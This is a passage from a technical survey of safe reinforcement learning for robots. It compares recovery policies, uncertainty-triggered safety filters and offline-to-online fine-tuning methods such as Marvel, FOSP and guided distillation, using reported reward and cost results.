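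Li and colleagues then replaced the world model with Recovery RL's critic on four simulated tasks. The number of episodes with failures rose by 14 to 92 per cent. The smallest increase was well within the variation between runs. The largest was in a football task, where a rolling ball makes the outcome harder to predict. The test can't separate the effects of simulating the current policy, the shorter horizon and the larger network.

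On three tasks with the physical arm, the full method had 73 per cent fewer failures on average than the same online training without a recovery policy. But Li and colleagues use PPO to train the task policy on the recovery policy's actions as well as its own. Daneshmand and colleagues set out to correct this mismatch.

### Treating uncertainty as danger

A world model can also wrongly predict that a dangerous action is safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen there, the imagined car jumped to a safe place. A recovery policy that relies on such predictions won't take over when the car heads into the forbidden area.

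The UNISafe method trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree. It treats strong disagreement as a failure, just like a collision. The recovery policy then learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. To set the limit on disagreement, the researchers measure it on recorded runs held back from training and choose a value that familiar steps rarely exceed.

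In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Without a filter, it failed in 41 per cent of 1,000 trials. A filter that ignored disagreement reduced this to 30 per cent, and UNISafe reduced it to 20 per cent. With two filters that used conservative training terms instead of a measure of disagreement, the arm failed in 33 and 41 per cent of trials.

UNISafe's caution led it to override the task policy 38 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the filter that ignored disagreement, and to leave 8 per cent of trials unfinished instead of 1 per cent. The limit on disagreement comes with a statistical guarantee, but this only limits how often familiar steps trigger false alarms. Seo and colleagues say that the model can still be wrong about a familiar situation, and they don't guarantee that the robot will avoid every failure.

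Several networks take longer to run than one. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use a critic that returns a risk estimate together with its uncertainty. Besides the estimate, the network returns three numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which give a variance of

$$\sigma^2=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

Training penalises a confident estimate that turns out wrong, so $\nu$ and $\alpha$ should be large only where the data supports the estimate. With $\beta=1$, the variance rises from 0.025 to 4 when $\nu$ falls from 10 to 0.5 and $\alpha$ from 5 to 1.5. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the variance is too high. When a physical arm was used to insert a USB plug, the limits were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for variance, so an action with a risk of 0.1 and a variance of 4 would trigger recovery because of its variance.

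This training does not directly require high variance for unlogged actions, so the variance for those actions is itself an extrapolation. Shithil and Liu checked the variance by training on 10, 50 and 100 per cent of 200 runs from one failure region, and the uncertainty there fell as the data increased.

They also measured how accurately SEVI and an ordinary risk critic classified whole runs as safe or unsafe, weighting the two classes equally so that guessing would score 50 per cent. When the surroundings changed, the ordinary critic's accuracy fell from 85 to 66 per cent on a simulated block task and from 70 to 58 per cent on the USB task, while SEVI's fell from 93 to 80 per cent and from 84 to 74 per cent. On the USB task with changed surroundings, most of SEVI's advantage came from fewer false alarms. It still missed 43 per cent of the unsafe runs, compared with 49 per cent for the ordinary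 critic.

Another experiment used the same offline-trained recovery policy with different critics and triggers. These are the average numbers of unsafe events during online training:

| Critic and trigger | Blocks | Moving a nut | USB plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic, risk only | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| SEVI's critic, risk only | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| SEVI's critic, risk or uncertainty | 154 | 310 | 15 |

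The new critic made little difference until its uncertainty could trigger recovery, so almost all of the reduction comes from this second trigger. The success rate on the USB task also rose, from 68 per cent with the ordinary critic to 83 per cent.

SEVI's recovery policy learns from recorded escapes and is trained to keep estimated risk low, but its training doesn't account for the uncertainty in those estimates. The trigger can detect when the robot is in an unfamiliar place, but the recovery policy still chooses its action based on what it learned from the same uncertain estimates. A term that keeps the policy close to the recorded escapes limits the danger if one of those escapes suits the situation.

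## Why can further training online undo an offline safe policy?

A recovery policy can guard a robot while it learns on the job, but it doesn't determine what the robot learns. Further training in the warehouse, or fine-tuning, can make a safe offline policy both unsafe and worse at its task. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CarCircle, where a simulated car circles within boundaries. The offline policy earned a reward of 265 with a cost of 14, below the limit of 20. After 100 updates of online training with the Lagrangian algorithm SAC-Lag, its reward was 73 and its cost was 71.

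Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to two effects of offline training, distorted critics and a Lagrange multiplier of the wrong size. Their method, Marvel, corrects the critics and changes how the multiplier adjusts. But the correction brings violations back when it removes pessimism about unfamiliar actions. That pessimism protects a robot that can't collect new data, but slows learning once the robot can.

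### Critics that discourage exploration

Most of the offline policies in these experiments came from CPQ, which raises the estimated cost of actions unlike those in the dataset. Because costs are sparse, its cost critic estimates a cost near zero for most familiar actions. The policy therefore favors actions like those in the dataset.

Suppose the warehouse log lacks turn D, which is slightly faster than the slow turn A. D has a future reward of 14 and a true cost of 9. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of cost, D is worth $14-0.5\times9=9.5$ and A is worth $12-0.5\times8=8$. But CPQ has raised D's estimated cost to 16, so D appears to be worth only $14-0.5\times16=6$. The robot therefore keeps taking A and seldom collects data that could correct the estimate.

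This fits the results on BallCircle, where a ball circles within boundaries. The offline policy had a reward of 166 and a cost of 11. After 100 updates of direct fine-tuning, the reward was 54.7 and the cost was zero. After 500 updates, the reward had recovered only to 176.6, while a policy trained online from scratch had reached 241.7 within the cost limit.

CPQ distorts the reward critic too, because it erases all reward that follows an action over the limit. To measure both distortions, Chen and colleagues ran the offline policy in the simulator and compared the order of the critics' estimates with the order of the actual totals. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These are the results for cost, before and after Marvel's repair:

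| Where the runs started | BallCircle, before | BallCircle, after | CarRun, before | CarRun, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded states and actions | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.43 | 0.49 |
| Random states and actions | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.24 | 0.13 |

In three of the four cases, the original cost critic tended to give higher estimates to states that turned out to have lower cost. The reward critic was no better before the repair. From recorded starts, its correlation was −0.39 on BallCircle and −0.51 on CarRun, and the repair raised both to 0.83. From random starts on CarRun, the repair raised it only from −0.11 to −0.01.

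### Re-evaluating the offline policy on the log

Marvel's repair, value pre-alignment, takes place before the robot collects any new data. It keeps the offline policy $\pi_0$ fixed and retrains both critics on the log without CPQ's penalty. For cost, the training target is

$$c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q_c(s',a')-\alpha_c\log\pi_0(a'\mid s')\big].$$

The target for reward replaces $c$ with $r$ and has its own weight $\alpha_r$. Both targets are those of fitted Q evaluation with an added logarithmic term. This term is larger in states where the policy spreads its probability across actions. It encourages exploration of those states in the reward critic and raises their estimated cost in the cost critic. Chen and colleagues gave the reward term a larger weight (0.001, versus 0.0005 for cost) to favour exploration early on.

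They prove that the error after $K$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathcal C\,\tilde\epsilon}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^{K}\times(\text{the error at the start}),$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the coverage ratio and $\tilde\epsilon$ is the fitting error of one round. With $\gamma=0.99$, less than 1 per cent of the starting error remains after 500 rounds. But the bound applies to the average error over the states and actions that the offline policy visits. Fine-tuning soon leads the robot to others.

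For those others, Chen and colleagues found the repaired critics too optimistic. Without the penalty, the critics can again predict a low cost for the full-throttle turn C. Chen and colleagues consider this optimism useful online because it encourages the robot to explore. In a warehouse, though, the robot would have to hit shelves to learn C's true cost.

*Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024), an earlier method for problems without costs, also re-evaluates the offline policy before fine-tuning. It adds a limit on how far the new policy may move from the old one, because overestimated values in unfamiliar states can destroy what the old policy had learned. Marvel has no such limit and relies on the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of cost against reward, to constrain the policy.

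### A price of the wrong size

CPQ doesn't produce a Lagrange multiplier, so fine-tuning has to start from a guessed value. BEAR-Lag produces one, but on BallCircle it was about 1,500, while SAC-Lag needed only about 0.65 online. This gap shows that an engineer can't simply reuse the offline multiplier online. It doesn't measure how much the right multiplier changes for a single algorithm, because the two values come from different algorithms.

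With a Lagrange multiplier of 1,500, the penalty for a single contact outweighs the reward for every delivery, and the robot learns to stand still. The standard update rule corrects this slowly. With a step size of 0.001, a limit of 20 and a robot that causes no contacts, the multiplier falls by 0.02 per update and takes about 75,000 updates to reach zero. Starting the multiplier at zero is less extreme, but the robot then ignores contacts until enough violations have raised it.

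Chen and colleagues found that, once the critics had been corrected, the ordinary update rule controlled cost well if they set the initial Lagrange multiplier (the penalty weight on cost) by hand, to 0.65 on BallCircle and 0.5 on CarRun. When the multiplier started at zero, the policy heavily violated the cost limit and learned more slowly. They found these values by experiment, which a policy's owner can't do in advance.

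Marvel therefore uses a PID controller, a standard device from control engineering that reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the trend:

$$\lambda_t=\max\big(0,\;K_p\,\tilde e_t+I_t+K_d\,D_t\big),$$
$$I_t=\max\big(0,\;I_{t-1}+K_i\,e_t\big),\qquad D_t=\max\big(0,\;\tilde c_t-\tilde c_{t-d}\big).$$

Here $e_t$ is the measured episode cost minus the limit, and $\tilde e_t$ is its running average. The first term raises the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the limit. The second, $I_t$, adds up past excesses, as the ordinary rule does. The third compares the smoothed cost $\tilde c_t$ with its value $d$ updates ago and raises the multiplier while the cost is increasing.

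With $K_i=0.001$, $K_p=K_d=0.01$ and no smoothing, suppose the cost has just risen by 20 and is now 50 over the limit. The proportional, integral and derivative terms are then 0.5, 0.05 and 0.2, which raise the Lagrange multiplier to 0.75. The ordinary rule with a step size of 0.001 would have raised it to only 0.05. Once the cost settles at the limit, the proportional and derivative terms vanish and only the integral term remains.

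The controller is adaptive because the three gains change as well. The first one follows

$$K_p\leftarrow K_p\Big(1+0.05\,\frac{\bar c-l}{\bar c}\Big),$$

where $\bar c$ is the recent average cost and $l$ the limit, and $K_i$ follows the same rule. At an average cost of 40 and a limit of 20, both gains grow by 2.5 per cent per update. At an average of 10, they shrink by 5 per cent. $K_d$ grows when the cost fluctuates. Every gain stays between a tenth of its starting value and ten times that value.

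The controller uses measured costs, so a bad cost critic can't hide a violation from it, but it can respond only after the violation.

### What fine-tuning achieved

Chen and colleagues used benchmark logs with some random driving added, and trained each method from five random seeds. Each update used three new episodes, so 100 updates correspond to 300 runs of the warehouse robot. The table gives reward and cost, again with a cost limit of 20. "Early" means after 100 updates and "final" means after 500, except on HalfCheetah, where they mean after 800 and 4,000.

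| Task | Offline policy | Direct, early | Direct, final | Marvel, early | Marvel, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0 / 11.0 | 54.7 / 0.0 | 176.6 / 18.5 | 580.3 / 19.2 | 603.9 / 19.8 |
| BallRun | 262.0 / 3.0 | 346.3 / 22.1 | 132.2 / 23.0 | 276.0 / 5.8 | 306.6 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 265.0 / 14.0 | 73.2 / 71.1 | 141.6 / 24.1 | 330.6 / 18.8 | 341.3 / 19.5 |
| CarRun | 544.0 / 72.0 | 383.9 / 64.4 | 391.4 / 16.9 | 537.9 / 17.0 | 547.5 / 18.2 |
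| HalfCheetah | 113.0 / 17.0 | 1,695.9 / 180.5 | 974.1 / 15.4 | 1,343.6 / 19.2 | 1,544.8 / 20.0 |

Direct fine-tuning made the policy too cautious on BallCircle, as expected if the critics were distorted. On CarCircle and HalfCheetah, it turned a safe policy into a very unsafe one, which excessive caution can't explain. A plausible cause is that the penalty for constraint violations started too low, but the scores don't establish this.

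CarRun shows why an owner might want to fine-tune. CPQ's policy had a real cost of 72, more than three times the limit, and nobody could have known this from the log. Fine-tuning with Marvel reduced the cost to 17 with hardly any loss of reward.

Marvel's final average costs on BallCircle and HalfCheetah are almost exactly at the limit, which tends to happen when a controller targets the limit. Some of the five runs behind each average probably exceeded it. On AntRun, a task with a four-legged robot, Marvel did not noticeably improve reward or cost.

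Starting from CPQ makes the gains look larger than they might otherwise. Chen and colleagues also trained a Constrained Decision Transformer offline. Without fine-tuning, it had a reward of 521.7 at a cost of 18.3 on BallCircle, and 328.7 at 18.1 on CarCircle. Both results are close to Marvel's, and the robot would have caused no collisions in training. But the transformer exceeded the cost limit on BallRun, CarRun and HalfCheetah.

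### Which repair matters, and what it costs

Chen and colleagues also tested Marvel with parts removed. With the repaired critics but the ordinary rule for updating the penalty weight, the cost took much longer to come down. With the new controller but the original critics, Marvel learned about as poorly as direct fine-tuning did. A controller with fixed gains kept the average cost near the limit, but the cost repeatedly swung well above it.

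They also varied the repair itself on BallCircle, always with the adaptive controller:

| Critics re-evaluated before fine-tuning | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with the logarithm term | 603.9 | 19.8 |
| Both, without it | 511.3 | 16.9 |
| Reward critic only | 364.7 | 11.2 |
| Cost critic only | 64.1 | 5.3 |
| Both, starting from new networks | 1.2 | 51.0 |

Repairing only the cost critic achieved almost nothing on this task, so the distorted reward critic was the bigger obstacle. Repairing only the reward critic was unstable on several tasks, and on CarRun it pushed the cost far over the limit. The new networks did worst, perhaps because the repair phase was too short for them to learn, so even CPQ's distorted critics contained useful information. The logarithm term has a surprisingly large effect, though part of the difference may be chance. With a weight of 0.001,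 the term changes a discounted total by about 0.5 if the logarithm is around 5 at each step, while the ball earns about 3 per step.

These final scores don't include violations during training. The training curves show an early spike in cost, which the controller then brings down. On CarRun, the spike was still present after 100 updates when the offline policy came from BEAR-Lag instead of CPQ. That policy was safe at the start, with a reward of 270 and a cost of 17, but after 100 updates Marvel had raised the reward to 410 and the cost to 60. Marvel therefore also made a safe policy unsafe for a few hundred runs, though by update 500 the reward was 510.5 and the cost was down to 19.2.

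Chen and colleagues partly address this by plotting the best reward so far against the total cost so far. In their plots, Marvel reached a given reward with less total cost than the alternatives. That cost does no physical damage in a simulation, but the warehouse owner would have to decide whether a faster robot is worth the pallets it breaks while learning.

### Keeping the offline policy as a guide

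Another option is to freeze the offline policy and train a second one alongside it. *Guided Online Distillation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a large Decision Transformer on expert demonstrations and lets it control the first part of each online episode. A network with about a tenth as many parameters controls the rest. The split changes in stages during training until the small network controls the whole episode. Because the large model goes first, the small network starts practicing from promising states that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

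An ordinary critic estimates the value of only the current policy, so steps from two different drivers would make its estimates inaccurate. The method therefore uses implicit Q-learning, which learns from recorded actions regardless of which driver chose them. It combines reward and cost with a fixed weight rather than an adjustable multiplier, so it does not guarantee that the policy meets a particular cost limit.

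On a car-circling task, the guide had a reward of 450 and a cost of 40. The small network finished with a reward of 688 and a cost of 3, while implicit Q-learning without a guide reached 631 and 18. In a driving test, the researchers replayed recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in a simulator, with 10,000 scenes for training and 1,000 for testing. The small network reached its destination in 73 per cent of the test scenes, compared with 54 per cent for the guide and 58 per cent for the better of two policies trained from scratch. The small network's average cost was 1.15, slightly above that policy's 1.05, so it succeeded more often but was not safer.

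Unlike the warehouse log, these demonstrations were nearly optimal and contained few dangerous situations, so the guide provided little information about collisions. The small network learned to avoid them mostly through its own errors during online training.

Guided training also depends on how good the guide policy is. Chen and colleagues tested jump-start reinforcement learning, the scheme on which Guided Online Distillation builds, with CPQ's policy as the guide. On BallCircle it ended with a reward of 1.6 and a cost of 165. They did not test Guided Online Distillation itself because its large transformer would have made the comparison unfair. Li, Liu and colleagues' own results for that method also suggest that the guide's quality matters, since replacing the transformer with a plain behaviour-cloned policy lowered success in the Waymo test from 73 to 63 per cent.

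### Fine-tuning through a world model

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, also freeze the offline policy, but let the program choose between the old and new policies at every step. Each policy proposes an action, and each action gets a score,

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\frac{Q_r(s,a)}{Q_r^{\max}}-\frac{Q_c(s,a)}{Q_c^{\max}},$$

which is its estimated reward minus its estimated cost, each as a share of the largest possible total. The chance of choosing an action is proportional to $\exp(\tilde Q/\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and scores of 0.3 for the old policy's action and 0.5 for the new one's, the robot follows the new policy 73 per cent of the time. The offline policy thus keeps control where the critics rate it higher, although the choice is only as good as those critics.

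FOSP works from camera images and lets the policy practise inside a world model between real episodes. Like FISOR, it favours reward where the policy is likely to avoid violations, and lower cost elsewhere. The log for each simulated task had 600 episodes, with equal shares from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. Cao and colleagues report these changes after half a million online steps, averaged over five training runs:

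| Task | Reward, before and after | Cost, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 → 21.5 | 1.4 → 0.2 |
| PointButton1 | 14.7 → 18.1 | 9.5 → 2.1 |
| PointPush1 | 4.0 → 13.2 | 18.1 → 0.1 |
| PointGoal2 | 8.1 → 13.5 | 7.5 → 0.23 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 → 14.5 | 1.6 → 0.07 |

Fine-tuning improved both numbers on every task. It also improved both for SafeDreamer, an earlier method that also uses a world model but no frozen policy, although SafeDreamer's rewards stayed lower. So direct fine-tuning doesn't always ruin a safe policy. When Cao and colleagues removed the frozen policy from FOSP, the switch from offline to online training became less stable. Chen and colleagues had tried the same kind of choice between two policies with CPQ's critics, and it failed on BallCircle, with a reward of −4.3 and a cost of 39.9. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a rule that uses critics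 to pick actions would probably do badly when those critics rank situations backwards.

The mix of safe and unsafe episodes in the log also mattered. FOSP often broke the constraints when most episodes were safe, and became too conservative to explore when most were unsafe. Cao and colleagues attribute both problems to the world model predicting costs poorly when it is trained on too few safe or too few unsafe episodes.

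They also tested FOSP on a physical robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. The log held 200 runs, 50 of them with a collision. The researchers then changed the shape of the obstacles, the shape of the target or the number of obstacles, and fine-tuned for 40 steps. Each percentage comes from 20 trials:

| New situation | Success before, during, after | Collisions before, during, after |
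|---|---|---|
| First | 40%, 45%, 65% | 50%, 40%, 20% |
| Second | 30%, 35%, 60% | 50%, 45%, 30% |
| Third | 20%, 40%, 50% | 60%, 40%, 20% |

The offline policy became unsafe as soon as the scene changed. Fine-tuning more than halved collisions in two of the three cases, but the arm still hit something in 40 to 45 per cent of trials during fine-tuning and in at least 20 per cent afterwards.

### Letting go gradually

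By late 2026, several researchers were trying to make the offline policy less cautious in stages. *ANCHOR* (2026) studies problems without cost limits and finds the same tension. Keeping the critic's full offline pessimism can lower the final reward, while leaving the offline data out of online training can make performance collapse. ANCHOR trains online without the offline data, but penalises the new policy for departing from the offline one and slowly reduces that penalty to zero. It also keeps a small part of the critic's pessimism. Gradually removing the penalty worked better than keeping it fixed or never using it.

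The method helped most when the offline policy had useful behaviour to preserve. The warehouse owner should therefore tie the robot to its old policy only if that policy is safe. Tying the agent to CPQ's policy on CarRun, which had a cost of 72, would have prolonged the violations.

Another option is to correct the critics with new data before changing the policy. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two methods of this kind from 2025. WSRL has a warm-up stage that recalibrates the offline critic using only online data. OPT trains a second critic on the log and a small set of new steps, then gradually changes how much weight each critic has. During WSRL's warm-up the robot still follows the offline policy, so it is as safe as that policy. Both methods were designed for reward alone, and a short warm-up might contain too few collisions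 to correct a cost critic.

*RBGA* (2026) does include costs. It fine-tunes policies for dexterous robot hands and uses the remaining cost budget to decide when a guide should act. Its multiplier starts at 0.001 and can't exceed 5, so it can't reach a value like BEAR-Lag's 1,500. The cap would be a problem on a task where a multiplier of 5 still left the cost above the limit.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a policy that collects new data has to meet the safety requirements of any online system, however it was trained. It recommends a safety layer or limited authority for the robot, together with strict monitoring. In Failure-Aware RL, by Li and colleagues, a world model and a recovery policy serve as such a layer. In simulation, fine-tuning with this layer led to 44 per cent fewer episodes with failures on average than the same fine-tuning without it.

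Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same offline policy with three standard safe algorithms. On a task where an arm pushes a puck within a boundary, the three algorithms ended with average returns between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for Failure-Aware RL. Li and colleagues suspect that the standard algorithms pull the policy away from situations where its offline training is useful. Even with the safety layer, a million steps of fine-tuning included between 879 and 3,393 episodes with a failure per task.
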